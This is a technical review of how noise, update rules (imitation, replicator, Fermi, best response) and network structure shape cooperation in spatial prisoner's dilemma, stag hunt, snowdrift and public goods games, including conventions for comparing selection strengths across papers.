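At high noise, the critical b falls to 1 on both the square and the kagome lattice, as Ohtsuki and Nowak's weak-selection correction for random networks would suggest. With four neighbours, T = b, R = 1 and S = P = 0, the correction under pairwise comparison is (1 − b)/2, which is added to S and subtracted from T. If b is 1.1, S becomes −0.05 and T becomes 1.15, so defection always gives the higher payoff. If b is 0.9, S becomes 0.05 and T becomes 0.85, so cooperation does. The population therefore switches from full cooperation to full defection as b passes 1, and the range of b in which both strategies survive disappears.

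When b is below 1, a cooperator earns more against a cooperator than a defector does. Szolnoki and colleagues call this range a stag hunt, although it is a borderline case because S = P, so a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating or defecting. In a large well-mixed population, cooperators would take over from any starting share.

On the square lattice, moderate noise lets defectors survive down to b = 0.940. At b = 0.95, two neighbouring defectors earn 2.85 each, and the cooperators beside them earn 3. At K = 0.01, these cooperators almost never copy the defectors, so the pair cannot grow. At K = 0.3, a cooperator who compares itself with one of the defectors copies it with probability 0.38, so groups of defectors can grow and split. In both games, moderate noise helps the strategy that earns slightly less in these comparisons to survive, which is cooperation when b is just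 above 1 and defection when b is just below 1.

### Groups instead of pairs

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, compared play in pairs and in groups to test whether cooperation on the square lattice still needs noise when people play in groups. They used the public goods game, with a multiplier r and groups of G players. The lower the r at which cooperators survive, the better the conditions for them.

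With groups of two, cooperation on the square lattice again does best at an intermediate noise level. At very low and very high noise, cooperators survive only if r exceeds G, the point at which a contribution returns its full value to the contributor. With groups of five, made up of a player and its four neighbours, the r that cooperators need to survive falls steadily as noise goes to zero. The honeycomb lattice changes in the same way when groups of four replace pairs. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute this to indirect links. Two neighbours of the same player aren't directly linked on the square lattice, but they affect each other's payoffs by contributing to the same pot, much as they would in a triangle. On the triangular lattice, which already has triangles, larger groups change the required r but not how it depends on noise.

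Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, derived some of these limits without simulation. They used random networks in which each player has four neighbours and groups contain five players, and tracked how many players of each strategy have 0 to 4 cooperating neighbours. At high noise, players copy each other almost at random, so the share of cooperators changes only through a small push proportional to (r − 5)/K. The population therefore moves to full cooperation if r is above 5 and to full defection if it is below, with no coexistence.

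At K = 0, only the order of payoffs matters, and in this model the order can change only where 5/r is a whole number. Cooperators survive above r = 2.5. Above r = 5 nearly everyone cooperates, but defectors never disappear completely. Groups of one or two defectors move around and merge, as they do on the lattice with self-play, until only one group is left. That group can't be removed without noise.

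### When players copy each other's noise level

So far, all players have had the same K. In *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov, 2009), each player starts with its own K, and players can copy a neighbour's K as well as its strategy. When a player revises, the Fermi rule with its own K gives the probability of copying. The player makes separate draws with this probability for the strategy and for K, so it may copy both, one or neither.

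K doesn't directly affect a player's payoff, but selection between noise levels is strong. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó simulated a million players on a square lattice at b = 1.05, starting with five noise levels. After about 1,000 sweeps, each giving every player one chance to revise on average, everyone used the same K, though both cooperators and defectors remained. The surviving K was always slightly below the one at which cooperators are most common when everyone has the same K. Letting noise levels evolve more slowly or more quickly than strategies changed how long this took but not which level won.

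To find the winning noise level precisely, they let two nearby values of K compete on small lattices, usually 2,000 times, and recorded which one took over more often. The advantage switches between the higher and lower value at the same K on lattices of different sizes, so small lattices are enough to locate it.

On the kagome lattice, the final noise level can depend on the players' starting levels. At b = 1.1, K moves towards zero if all players start below 0.038, and towards 0.212 if they all start above it, within the range where cooperators can survive. When the starting levels cover both ranges, K also moves towards 0.212. Above b = 1.182, the level near zero is the only attractor, which fits the advantage that triangles give cooperators at low noise.

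When b is below 1, selection favours the lowest K at which defectors can still survive, and nearly everyone cooperates at that K. So on both lattices, whether b is above or below 1, the population ends up close to a local maximum of cooperation when players copy the noise levels of successful neighbours.

Selection among noise levels depends on both strategies being present. In one run at b = 1.05, all the starting noise levels were outside the range in which cooperators survive, and the last cooperator disappeared after 2,600 sweeps. From then on every player earned zero, so the noise levels drifted at random until one took over. A little strategy mutation restores selection. With b = 1.1 and a mutation rate of 2%, the favoured noise level was about 0.25, although cooperators could not survive at that value of b without mutation.

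### Sensitive and erratic players off the lattice

In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) also let noise evolve, but they use a well-mixed population and introspection instead of imitation. Pairs of players revise their strategies many times, and each player has its own selection strength β, which the paper calls sensitivity. Players with higher average payoffs then have more offspring, who inherit their β with small mutations.

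In the prisoner's dilemma, players' sensitivity to payoffs, β, often rises without limit. The more sensitive player of a pair defects more reliably and so earns more, and as everyone becomes more sensitive, cooperation disappears. On the square lattice, by contrast, selection in the same game settles on a moderate noise level at which cooperators survive. Evolving noise therefore does not always favour cooperation, though the two models differ in both their update rule and who meets whom.

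In snowdrift games β often stops at a finite value, because an erratic player can gain from its mistakes. In one example, R = 1, S = 0.1, T = 1.5 and P = 0, and an erratic player with β = 2 meets a sensitive one with β = 16. At first the erratic player cooperates and earns 0.1, while the sensitive one defects and earns 1.5. The erratic player would lose only 0.1 by defecting, so it switches with probability 0.45 when it revises. If it does, both earn nothing, and the sensitive player switches to cooperation with probability 0.83 when its turn comes. The erratic player then earns 1.5. It would lose 0.5 by switching back, which it does with probability only 0.27. Over time the erratic player earns more than the sensitive one.

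In some stag hunts the population splits into groups with different sensitivities, so no single noise level wins.

### Players and surroundings that differ

Fewer studies have examined a fixed mixture of noise levels. *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (2016) combines rational players, who tend to imitate richer neighbours, with irrational ones, and finds that the outcome depends strongly on the amount of noise and the multiplier r.

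Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, studies update rules under weak selection when players differ in how many neighbours they consult and how much weight they give their own payoff. These differences hardly matter when everyone has the same number of neighbours, as on a lattice. On networks with a few highly connected players, cooperation evolves more easily if those players consult more neighbours and give more weight to their own payoff.

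Noise can also come from the surroundings rather than from copying. Kim and Son (2026), in *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation*, studied a line of sites, some vacant, whose quality affects how likely players are to die. When quality fluctuated from moment to moment, cooperators had an advantage over a wider range of conditions, but the whole population also died out over a wider range. Permanent differences between sites had almost no effect. In *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025), the payoffs fluctuate, and moderate fluctuation lets cooperators and defectors coexist in a prisoner's dilemma.

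Other features of a model can also make cooperation peak at a particular noise level. In *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation* (2026), noise on a two-dimensional lattice breaks up clusters of cooperators and lowers the highest cost of cooperating at which they can survive. But when the players' interactions scale with their wealth, noise also helps the clusters expand, and cooperators do best at an intermediate level.

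## How does the choice of rule change results in the three games?

In 1992, Nowak and May found that cooperators can thrive in a prisoner's dilemma when players sit on a square lattice and copy the highest earner nearby. In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli put the snowdrift game on the same kind of lattice and often found fewer cooperators than in a well-mixed population. This was surprising because the snowdrift game is the milder dilemma, in which some cooperators survive even in a well-mixed population, while none do in the prisoner's dilemma.

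In both studies, players had eight neighbours and mutual cooperation gave each player R = 1. Nowak and May set S to 0 and P to 0 or slightly less, and varied T between 1 and 2. Hauert and Doebeli varied T over the same range but set P to 0 and S to 2 − T. With these payoffs, the replicator equation predicts that the share of cooperators will be 2 − T. The share on the lattice was higher only when T was low.

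Hauert and Doebeli's explanation was that the payoffs of the snowdrift game stop clusters of cooperators from growing. But Roca and colleagues point out that when P = 0, the prisoner's dilemma turns into the snowdrift game as S rises through 0, and that Nowak and May's games lie almost exactly on that border. Neither the payoffs nor the equilibria change abruptly there, so it is hard to see why clusters should grow on one side and not on the other.

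The two studies also used different update rules, unconditional imitation in Nowak and May's and the replicator rule in Hauert and Doebeli's. A 1996 study of the snowdrift game by Timothy Killingback and Doebeli used unconditional imitation and found that the lattice helped cooperation. When Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules, the results were similar for the two games but differed between the rules. Under either rule, the lattice helps cooperators at low T, but it stops helping at about T = 1.7 under unconditional imitation and about T = 1.15 under the replicator rule. Above that point, the lattice has fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population in the snowdrift game. It can't reduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a well-mixed population has no cooperators there. In snowdrift games with T between about 1.15 and 1.7, the lattice therefore helps cooperators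 under unconditional imitation but hurts them under the replicator rule.

### Simulating the whole range of games

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated all three games. They kept R = 1 and P = 0 and varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, which gives 1,681 games. Those with S below 0 and T above 1 are prisoner's dilemmas, those with S below 0 and T below 1 are stag hunts, and those with S above 0 and T above 1 are snowdrift games. In the remaining quarter, the harmony game, cooperating always gives the higher payoff. They ran each game 100 times. Each run had 10,000 players, half of whom started as cooperators, and each player revised their strategy 10,000 times.

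On a lattice, unlike in a well-mixed population, players have few partners, and those partners are often each other's partners too. To separate these two effects, Roca and colleagues also ran every game on random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours as on the lattice but triangles of mutual neighbours are rare. The clustering coefficient, the probability that two neighbours of a player are neighbours themselves, is 0 on the lattice with four neighbours, 0.4 on the triangular lattice with six, and 0.43 on the square lattice with eight.

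Under the replicator rule, networks hardly matter in the prisoner's dilemma. This is consistent with cooperators surviving on lattices at moderate noise, because a range such as T = 1 to 1.078 covers only one step of this grid. Networks increase cooperation in stag hunts and reduce it in snowdrift games. On random networks, both effects are weak and fade as players get more neighbours. A lattice with four neighbours gives much the same results, but with six or eight neighbours the increase in stag hunts becomes large and the decrease in snowdrift games grows somewhat.

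Triangles therefore matter more than the distance between players. Rewiring 1% of the links at random brings distant players much closer together but leaves most triangles intact, and it made almost no difference to the outcome. The role of triangles also resolves a disagreement between two groups. Michael Cohen and colleagues had found that random networks support cooperation as well as lattices do, while Margarita Ifti and colleagues had found that cooperation depends on clustering. Cohen's group used lattices with four neighbours per player, which contain no triangles, and Ifti's group used lattices with eight, which do.

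The results barely change under a variant of the replicator rule in which players compare themselves with all their neighbours at once. Under a Moran rule, in which a player copies a neighbour or keeps its own strategy with probabilities proportional to payoffs, all the effects shrink, though lattices still help somewhat in stag hunts.

Unconditional imitation gives very different results. With this rule, even random networks promote cooperation in stag hunts and, to some degree, in the prisoner's dilemma. On lattices with six or eight neighbours, nearly all stag hunts end in full cooperation, and cooperators also do well in many snowdrift games and prisoner's dilemmas. No other rule that Roca and colleagues simulated gave cooperators a substantial advantage in the prisoner's dilemma. Nowak and May's result is correct, but it depends on their use of unconditional imitation.

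### How clusters grow and break up

Replacing a defecting neighbour with a cooperating one raises a cooperator's payoff by R − S and a defector's by T − P. In a stag hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, the cooperator gains 1.65 and the defector 0.65. In a snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, the cooperator gains 0.5 and the defector 1.5. Clustering cooperators therefore favours cooperation in the stag hunt and defection in the snowdrift game.

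The stag hunt's tipping point is 65% cooperators, so a well-mixed population that starts with half cooperating ends in full defection. On the lattice with eight neighbours and the replicator rule, cooperators who start with few other cooperators around them die out early. Those who start in neighbourhoods above the tipping point survive and convert the defectors beside them. As on the kagome lattice, triangles help cooperation spread, because a convert already has several cooperating neighbours. The clusters of cooperators eventually fill the lattice.

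In the snowdrift game, a cluster of cooperators mainly raises the payoffs of neighboring defectors. Cooperators then copy those defectors, and the cluster breaks up while it is still small. The clusters may never grow large enough to have much effect, which would explain why the harm in snowdrift games is smaller than the benefit in stag hunts.

Roca and colleagues sum this up by saying that the lattice replaces the overall share of cooperators with a higher local share. The argument works for players on the edges of clusters, whose revisions decide whether the clusters grow. It cannot be true of the average player, because when everyone has the same number of neighbours, the local shares average out to the overall share.

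#### Straight edges

Unconditional imitation helps cooperators even in the snowdrift game because it keeps those edges straight. On a straight edge between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours out of eight and a defector has three. The cooperator earns 5 + 3S and the defector 3T, so the edge moves into defecting territory if

T − S < 5/3.

In the snowdrift game above, the cooperator earns 6.5 and the defector 4.5. Under unconditional imitation, every defector along the edge becomes a cooperator at its next revision, and the edge advances by a whole row. Under the replicator rule, a defector on the edge picks a cooperator as its model with probability 3/8 and then copies it with probability 1/6, so on average only one in sixteen converts at each step. The edge becomes ragged, and some defectors end up with five cooperating neighbours. These defectors earn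 7.5, more than a cooperator with the same number, so cooperators start to copy them.

With six neighbours the condition is T − S < 2. On the lattice with eight neighbours, a cluster of cooperators two players wide and three long can start growing, so the outcome under unconditional imitation hardly depends on the starting share of cooperators. Roca and colleagues got the same dividing line with starting shares of one third, one half and two thirds. Under the replicator rule, the line in stag hunts moves with the starting share.

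Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, simulated Nowak and May's game near this line, both on the lattice and on a random network where everyone has eight neighbours. The simulations used 10,000 players, S = P = 0 and 1,000 runs for each T.

| T | Cooperators on the lattice | T | Cooperators on the random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 43% | 1.10 | 92% |
| 1.65 | 21% | 1.45 | 19% |
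| 1.67 | 0.02% | 1.55 to 1.95 | Around 0.1% |

At high T, the few remaining cooperators on the lattice form solid rectangles of at least three by three. The player in the middle of such a block has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8, while the best-placed defector outside earns 3T, which is at most 6. The middle player touches all the others, so none of them has reason to copy a defector. On the random network, the remaining cooperators usually form a star, in which one player and all eight of its neighbours cooperate. The neighbours each earn only 1, but they keep copying the player at the centre, who earns 8.

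#### Does it matter whether everyone revises at once?

Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected in 1993 that cooperation disappeared in one of Nowak and May's games when players revised one at a time instead of all together. Roca and colleagues ran all their simulations both ways. The results were virtually identical under the replicator rule. Under unconditional imitation, they differed mainly in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3, the region from which Huberman and Glance had picked their game.

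### Networks with hubs

On scale-free networks, most players have few neighbours and a few hubs have a great many. Francisco Santos and colleagues had found that such networks favour cooperation, and Roca and colleagues tested how much this depends on the update rule. They compared three kinds of network, each averaging eight neighbours per player: one where everyone has exactly eight, one where the number varies moderately, and a scale-free one.

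In snowdrift games, cooperation rises with each increase in inequality under both the replicator rule and unconditional imitation. In the other two games, the effect is weaker and depends on the rule. Under unconditional imitation, inequality reduces cooperation in stag hunts, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is highest on the network with moderate variation.

Hubs earn more than others because they play more games, so their neighbours tend to copy them. This eventually leaves a defecting hub with no cooperators to exploit, whereas a cooperating hub earns more as its neighbours become cooperators. With S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, a cooperating hub with 40 neighbours earns at least 20, while a defector with eight neighbours earns at most 12. A cooperating hub gains from every link only if S is positive, which is why the benefit occurs mainly in snowdrift games.

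The results can also depend on the convention for which payoff is set to zero. Under the replicator rule, adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing when all players have the same number of neighbours. On a scale-free network, it raises hubs' total payoffs more than other players', so results obtained with P = 0 may not hold for the same game with a different zero point.

### Best response on networks

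Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, repeated the exercise using noiseless best response. Each player revised their strategy with probability 0.1 at each step. If all players revised their strategies at every step, a population could flip endlessly between full cooperation and full defection.

When half the population started as cooperators, the results were nearly the same on lattices, random networks, scale-free networks and in a well-mixed population. This is expected in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best response whatever the neighbours do. In stag hunts, on every network, the population cooperates if S > T − 1, which is the condition for cooperation to be risk-dominant, and defects otherwise. Noiseless best response from an even start therefore leads to the same strategy that the logit rule favours in the long run.

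Roca and colleagues also report that the average level of cooperation across all snowdrift games is the same on every network. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network could change the results of individual games without changing the average. Under best response, exchanging the two strategies turns the game with values S and T − 1 into the game with those two values swapped. If half the population starts as cooperators, the shares of cooperators in the two games must therefore add up to 1, and the average over all snowdrift games is one half on any network.

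In the snowdrift game, the choice of rule does change some results. In 2005 Marko Sysi-Aho and colleagues applied best response to Hauert and Doebeli's games, where S = 2 − T, and found the opposite of Hauert and Doebeli's pattern. The lattice reduced cooperation at low T and increased it at high T. A player with eight neighbours, n of whom cooperate, does better by cooperating if n is less than 8(2 − T). At T = 1.95, this means that a player cooperates only if none of its neighbours does. Once the population has settled, every defector therefore has at least one cooperating neighbour. Each cooperator has only eight neighbours, so at least one player in nine cooperates, or 11%, compared with 5% in a well-mixed population. At T = 1.05 the roles are reversed, and at least one player in nine defects. Because n is a whole number, the share of cooperators changes in steps as T rises.

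#### When cooperators start as a minority

Under best response, the starting share of cooperators matters in stag hunts. If a third of the players cooperate at first, a well-mixed population reaches full cooperation in about a quarter of the stag hunts on the grid. A lattice does so in about half, the same as from an even start. If two thirds cooperate at first, the well-mixed population cooperates in about three quarters of the stag hunts and the lattice again in only half. So a lattice helps cooperators who start as a minority and hurts those who start as a majority.

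Clusters again explain this, although the players now compare their own options. On the lattice with eight neighbours, a defector on a straight edge has three cooperating neighbours and switches if S > 3(T − 1)/5. A cooperator on the edge has five and switches if S < 5(T − 1)/3. Between these values the edge does not move. But where the edge has a kink, the defector in the corner has four cooperating and four defecting neighbours and switches if S > T − 1. The kink then moves along the edge as one defector after another switches.

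In one example, S is −0.6 and T is 0.2. The tipping point is 43% cooperators, so one third would be too few in a well-mixed population. On the lattice, straight edges stall, but kinks in them let clusters of cooperators grow until everyone cooperates. Some runs instead ended with cooperators and defectors side by side because all the edges had become straight or diagonal. Such runs were rarer on larger lattices. With four neighbours, diagonal edges move as easily as kinks, and no run got stuck.

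Random and scale-free networks showed a weaker version of the same effect, for which Roca and colleagues have no firm explanation. They suspect that real economic agents behave more like best responders than like imitators, in which case networks would matter less in economic life than most simulations suggest. Their simulations cannot test whether people behave this way.

### The Fermi rule between these cases

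Roca and colleagues used the Fermi rule to vary selection strength while keeping everything else the same. They ran it at β = 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on the lattice with eight neighbours and on scale-free networks.

At β = 10, the Fermi rule gives results similar to those of the replicator rule, even though the copying probabilities are very different. In the snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, a player copies a neighbour who earned 0.5 more with probability 0.993 under the Fermi rule and 0.04 under the replicator rule. Under both rules, players compare themselves with one random neighbour and almost never copy a lower earner. These shared features seem to matter more for the final outcome than how likely players are to copy a higher earner.

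Pereda and Muller (2026), in *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks*, made a similar check at K = 0.1 (β = 10). They studied a prisoner's dilemma in which watchful cooperators reduce the temptation to defect, using random and scale-free networks of 1,000 players. The two rules produced the same overall pattern on all four networks. The average difference between their results was largest on the scale-free network with 16 neighbours per player.

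As β falls, the network has less effect, and by β = 0.01 the population behaves much as it would without one, so a network effect measured at β = 10 does not predict what happens at β = 0.01. The effects on stag hunts and snowdrift games also become more alike, as the weak-selection formulas predict. When the probability of copying is close to one half regardless of payoffs, a change that payoffs produce in one neighbourhood spreads at random through the population before it can influence the players who caused it, and strong clusters do not form.

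### Hauert's earlier survey

Roca and colleagues present their results as a refutation of Hauert's *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games* (2002), in which they take him to argue that the effect of a lattice hardly depends on the update rule. Hauert describes his general conclusions as "almost independent of the update rule of the lattice", but by that rule he means whether players revise all together or one at a time, and Roca and colleagues largely agree with him about that. He says that more randomness in the rules the players follow brings the results closer to those of a well-mixed population.

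Hauert's results for the prisoner's dilemma are also closer to those of Roca and colleagues than the dispute suggests. Hauert simulated unconditional imitation, the replicator rule and copying in proportion to payoffs, and found that lattices help in a "small but important" range of prisoner's dilemmas. Randomness in the rule shrinks this range, and cooperators can hardly persist under proportional copying. Roca and colleagues look at the whole square of games and call the same kind of effect negligible.

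Roca and colleagues' technical objection, that Hauert's runs were too short, is more serious. Hauert ran each population of 51 × 51 players for 24 generations and then averaged over another 24. He reasoned that a strategy needs about 25 generations to cross the lattice, so stopping early would keep the lattice's limited size from affecting the results. He also warned that populations near the border between cooperation and defection can take extremely long to settle. Roca and colleagues found that lattices of this size need well over a thousand steps. A rough calculation supports them. In the stag hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, a defector on a straight edge converts with probability 1/32 per generation under the replicator rule, so the edge moves only a row or two in 48 generations. The length of the runs matters particularly for stag hunts. Hauert found that lattices even out differences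 between starting shares, but in the longer runs lattices helped cooperators from every starting share that Roca and colleagues tried.

Hauert's later work resolves most of the disagreement. In *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, Hauert (2006) calls the size of spatial effects "quite sensitive" to how players update. His online EvoLudo tutorial *Social Dilemmas* adds that Moran-type updating largely removes the harm that lattices do to cooperation in snowdrift games.

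The table gives the effect of the lattice with eight neighbours, compared with a well-mixed population that also starts with half cooperators.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator rule | Almost none | Much more cooperation | Somewhat less cooperation, except at low T |
| Moran rule | Almost none | Slightly more | Very small |
| Unconditional imitation | More cooperation, mostly where T − S is below 5/3 | Nearly full cooperation | More cooperation, except at high T |
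| Fermi, β = 10 | Almost none | Much more | Somewhat less |
| Fermi, β = 0.01 | Almost none | Very small | Very small |
| Best response | None | None from an even start | Less at low T, more at high T |

### Comparing and mixing imitation with best response

*Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026) extends the comparison to a snowdrift game with a third strategy, solving the problem alone. Clearing the road gives each player a benefit b and costs 2 in total, which two cooperators share. A player who solves the problem alone pays a cost a, between 1 and 2, and gets b for certain. In earlier simulations with imitation, networks had widened the range of games in which cooperators survive, but under the logit rule, small neighbourhoods often narrowed it.

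A simple calculation accounts for most of this. For cooperation to last, it has to be the best choice for a player with exactly one cooperating neighbour. With z neighbours, such a player earns zb − (2z − 1) by cooperating, b by defecting and z(b − a) by going it alone. Cooperation therefore requires

b > (2z − 1)/(z − 1) and a > (2z − 1)/z.

| Neighbours | Benefit b must exceed | Cost a of the solo option must exceed |
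|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.88 |

With fewer neighbours, cooperators can survive against a cheaper solo option, but only if the benefit is larger. Simulations at low noise mostly match these thresholds, although with four neighbours cooperators can survive at lower values of a when b exceeds 3. Takesue also cites a three-strategy game in which the contrast is reversed, with networks hurting cooperation under imitation and helping it under best response, so neither kind of rule is more cooperative in general.

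Other studies let several rules coexist in one population. In *When groups attract* (2026), the rules spread along with the strategies, and imitators can base their choices on the success of individuals or of whole groups.

When a population mixes imitators and best responders, each kind changes the conditions for the other. *Evolving Rules* (2025) describes an earlier model by Juang (2002) in which both kinds meet at random to play two-strategy coordination games. If no player switches rules, the proportion of imitators to best responders determines which outcome the population reaches in the long run.

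The paper's own model is a market in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total output lowers the price. In the long run, the imitators earn strictly more than the best responders. For example, suppose that two firms have no production costs and the price is 12 minus total output. If the imitator produces 6 and the best responder 3, the price is 3, so the imitator earns 18 and the best responder 9. The best responder cannot earn more than 9 while its rival produces 6, and the imitator sees nobody more successful to copy. Two best responders would each settle at 4 units and earn 16. The imitator gains because it does not cut its output when total output is high, so the best responder cuts its own instead.

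## What does a reported value such as K = 0.1 mean?

K = 0.1 means very little without the scale of the payoffs because, as Altrock and Traulsen point out, multiplying all payoffs by λ has the same effect as multiplying β = 1/K by λ. At K = 0.1, a player has a probability of 0.731 of copying a neighbour who earned 0.1 more. If a modeller multiplies every payoff by ten and keeps K = 0.1, the probability of copying the same neighbour rises to 0.99995.

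*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) uses this equivalence to vary the stakes in a population of 100 imitators without changing the ranking of the payoffs. When payoffs are a hundredth of their baseline size, a lone mutant takes over with a probability close to 0.01, as it would by chance alone. At the baseline and at ten times the baseline, players who always defect resist all three cooperative strategies.

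### Totals or averages?

Suppose every player has four neighbours, K is 0.1, and a neighbour's total payoff is 1 higher than the player's own. If players compare totals, the player copies the neighbour with probability 0.99995. If they compare averages per game, the difference is 0.25 and the probability is 0.92. When the higher earner compares itself with the lower earner, it copies the lower earner about once in 22,000 comparisons with totals and once in 13 with averages.

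When everyone plays the same number of games, n, the choice between total and average payoffs only changes the strength of selection. Using totals is the same as using averages with β multiplied by n. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, note that researchers long treated the two methods as interchangeable because they mostly studied lattices.

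On a network with hubs, no change in β makes comparing total payoffs equivalent to comparing average payoffs. For example, suppose that in the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.2, a cooperating hub has 40 neighbours, half of whom cooperate. One of its neighbours is a defector with four neighbours, two of whom cooperate. The hub's total is 20 and the defector's is 2.4, so the defector is almost certain to copy the hub if it compares totals. The hub's average is 0.5 and the defector's is 0.6, so at K = 0.1 the defector copies the hub with probability 0.27 if it compares averages.

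Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, gradually changed players' payoffs from totals to averages. The advantage that hubs give cooperators shrank steadily, until cooperation was no higher than on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. With totals, strategies spread mostly from players with many neighbours to players with few, but with full averaging the direction reversed.

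Maciejewski and colleagues worked out the extreme case, a very large star network with a single hub. In the donation game, weak selection under the Fermi rule favours cooperation there if b/c exceeds 3 when players compare total payoffs, but no benefit is large enough when they compare average payoffs.

### Why the zero point matters

A constant added to every payoff cancels out when everyone plays the same number of games or when players compare average payoffs. When they compare totals, adding a constant a increases player j's lead over player i by a(k_j − k_i), where k_j and k_i are their numbers of neighbours. Suppose a hub with 40 neighbours and a player with four have equal totals. Adding 0.01 to every payoff puts the hub ahead by 0.36, which at K = 0.1 raises the player's probability of copying the hub from 0.5 to 0.97. Subtracting 0.01 instead lowers it to 0.03.

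In *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009), Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci tested such shifts in snowdrift games under the replicator rule, with 4,900 players who had four neighbours on average. When they subtracted 1 from every payoff, scale-free networks seemed to support less cooperation than a square lattice. When they added 1, scale-free networks did little better than random ones.

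Their remedy is to subtract from each game's payoff the amount a player can guarantee itself, which is P in the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt and S in the snowdrift game. Results then no longer depend on the zero point, and hubs can still earn more by playing more games. But this sets the zero point by convention, and in some applications the zero point has a real meaning. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, treats a negative constant as the cost of taking part in a game. Even a fairly small cost removes the benefit of hubs, because well-connected players then earn less than others and their neighbours stop copying them.

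Maciejewski and colleagues set the payoff for mutual defection to zero and say that this loses no generality. That is true when payoffs are averaged over interactions, but not, in general, when they are totalled. Their threshold of 3 on the star still holds, because adding a constant to every payoff raises the hub's total equally whether it cooperates or defects, and under weak selection this favours neither strategy. Under stronger selection, the threshold may not hold.

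### One game or many?

Players may also compare the outcomes of single games instead of averages over many. Suppose the player who might be copied is ahead by 1 half the time and behind by 0.5 the other half. The average lead is 0.25, which gives a copying probability of 0.92 at K = 0.1. But a player who sees only one outcome copies with probability 0.99995 in the first case and 0.007 in the second, or 0.50 on average. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (2026) avoids the error of applying the Fermi function to the average payoff by averaging the copying probabilities over different neighbourhoods in its calculations.

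The replicator rule does not have this problem because its copying probabilities are proportional to payoff differences. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) contrasts it with the nonlinear Fermi rule.

With single outcomes, β can change where even a large well-mixed population settles. In the model of Wei, Lin and Wu (2019), in *Vaccination dilemma on an evolving social network*, people decide each season whether to pay a cost V for vaccination. Unvaccinated people either stay healthy at no cost or fall ill at a cost C, and everyone compares their own outcome with another person's. If all social ties are equally durable, the vaccinated share settles at

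x* = 1 − (1/R₀)(1 + tanh[βV/2]/tanh[β(C − V)/2]),

where R₀ is the number of people that one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. With V = 0.2, C = 1 and R₀ = 3, the share is 58% when β is very small, 41% at β = 10 and 33% when β is very large. If people compared average costs, it would be 58% at any β. When β is very large, only the order of the outcomes matters, so a healthy unvaccinated person, who is 0.2 better off than a vaccinated one, has as much influence as an ill one, who is 0.8 worse off.

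### Converting between conventions

When everyone plays the same number of games, three steps put values from different papers on one scale:

1. If the paper gives K, take β = 1/K.
2. If players compare totals, multiply β by the number of games that each player's total covers. If they compare averages, leave β as it is.
3. Multiply by a payoff difference that is meaningful in the game, such as R − P.

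If B is R − P divided by K, multiplied by the number of games when payoffs are totalled rather than averaged, a player copies another who earned R − P more per game with odds of exp(B) to 1. In the weak prisoner's dilemma on the square lattice, cooperation does best near K = 0.32 when payoffs are totalled over four games. Since R − P is 1, B is about 12.5. If all the payoffs were doubled and then averaged instead of totalled, the same behaviour would require K = 0.16, or β = 1/K = 6.25.

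If the number of games varies between players, the mean gives only a rough conversion. Villegas and Meloni note that in the mean-field approximation only the product of β and the mean number of games matters. If that product is 1 and the mean is 20 games per player, β is 0.05 on totals. *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma* (2010) multiplies each player's average payoff by the mean number of neighbours. This makes averages about as large as totals, so the same β can be used for both. The scaling equalises the strength of selection but does not restore the hubs' advantage.

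Some differences between update rules also amount to a change in β. If a player compares its payoff with the average of a group of n that includes itself, the payoff gap is (n − 1)/n times what it would be if the average left the player out. In a group of five, β = 10 with the player included therefore has the same effect as β = 8 with the player left out.

In a large well-mixed population, players might compare their own payoff with the population average before copying a random player. If cooperators make up a share x of the population and earn Δ more than defectors, a defector is xΔ below the average and a cooperator is (1 − x)Δ above it. These two gaps add up to Δ, whereas the gaps in a direct comparison add up to 2Δ. Comparing with the average therefore has the same effect as halving β when selection is weak. No single factor converts one rule into the other when selection is stronger.

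A linear rule cannot match a Fermi rule with a large β. Maciejewski and colleagues describe a linear rule in which a player copies with probability 1/2 plus the payoff difference divided by α. To keep this probability between 0 and 1, α must be at least twice the range of possible payoffs. When the payoff difference is near zero, the copying probability therefore rises no more steeply than under a Fermi rule with β equal to 2 divided by the range. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.05 and average payoffs, this limits β to about 1.9, compared with 40 for K = 0.1 when payoffs are added up over four games.

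### Values in recent papers

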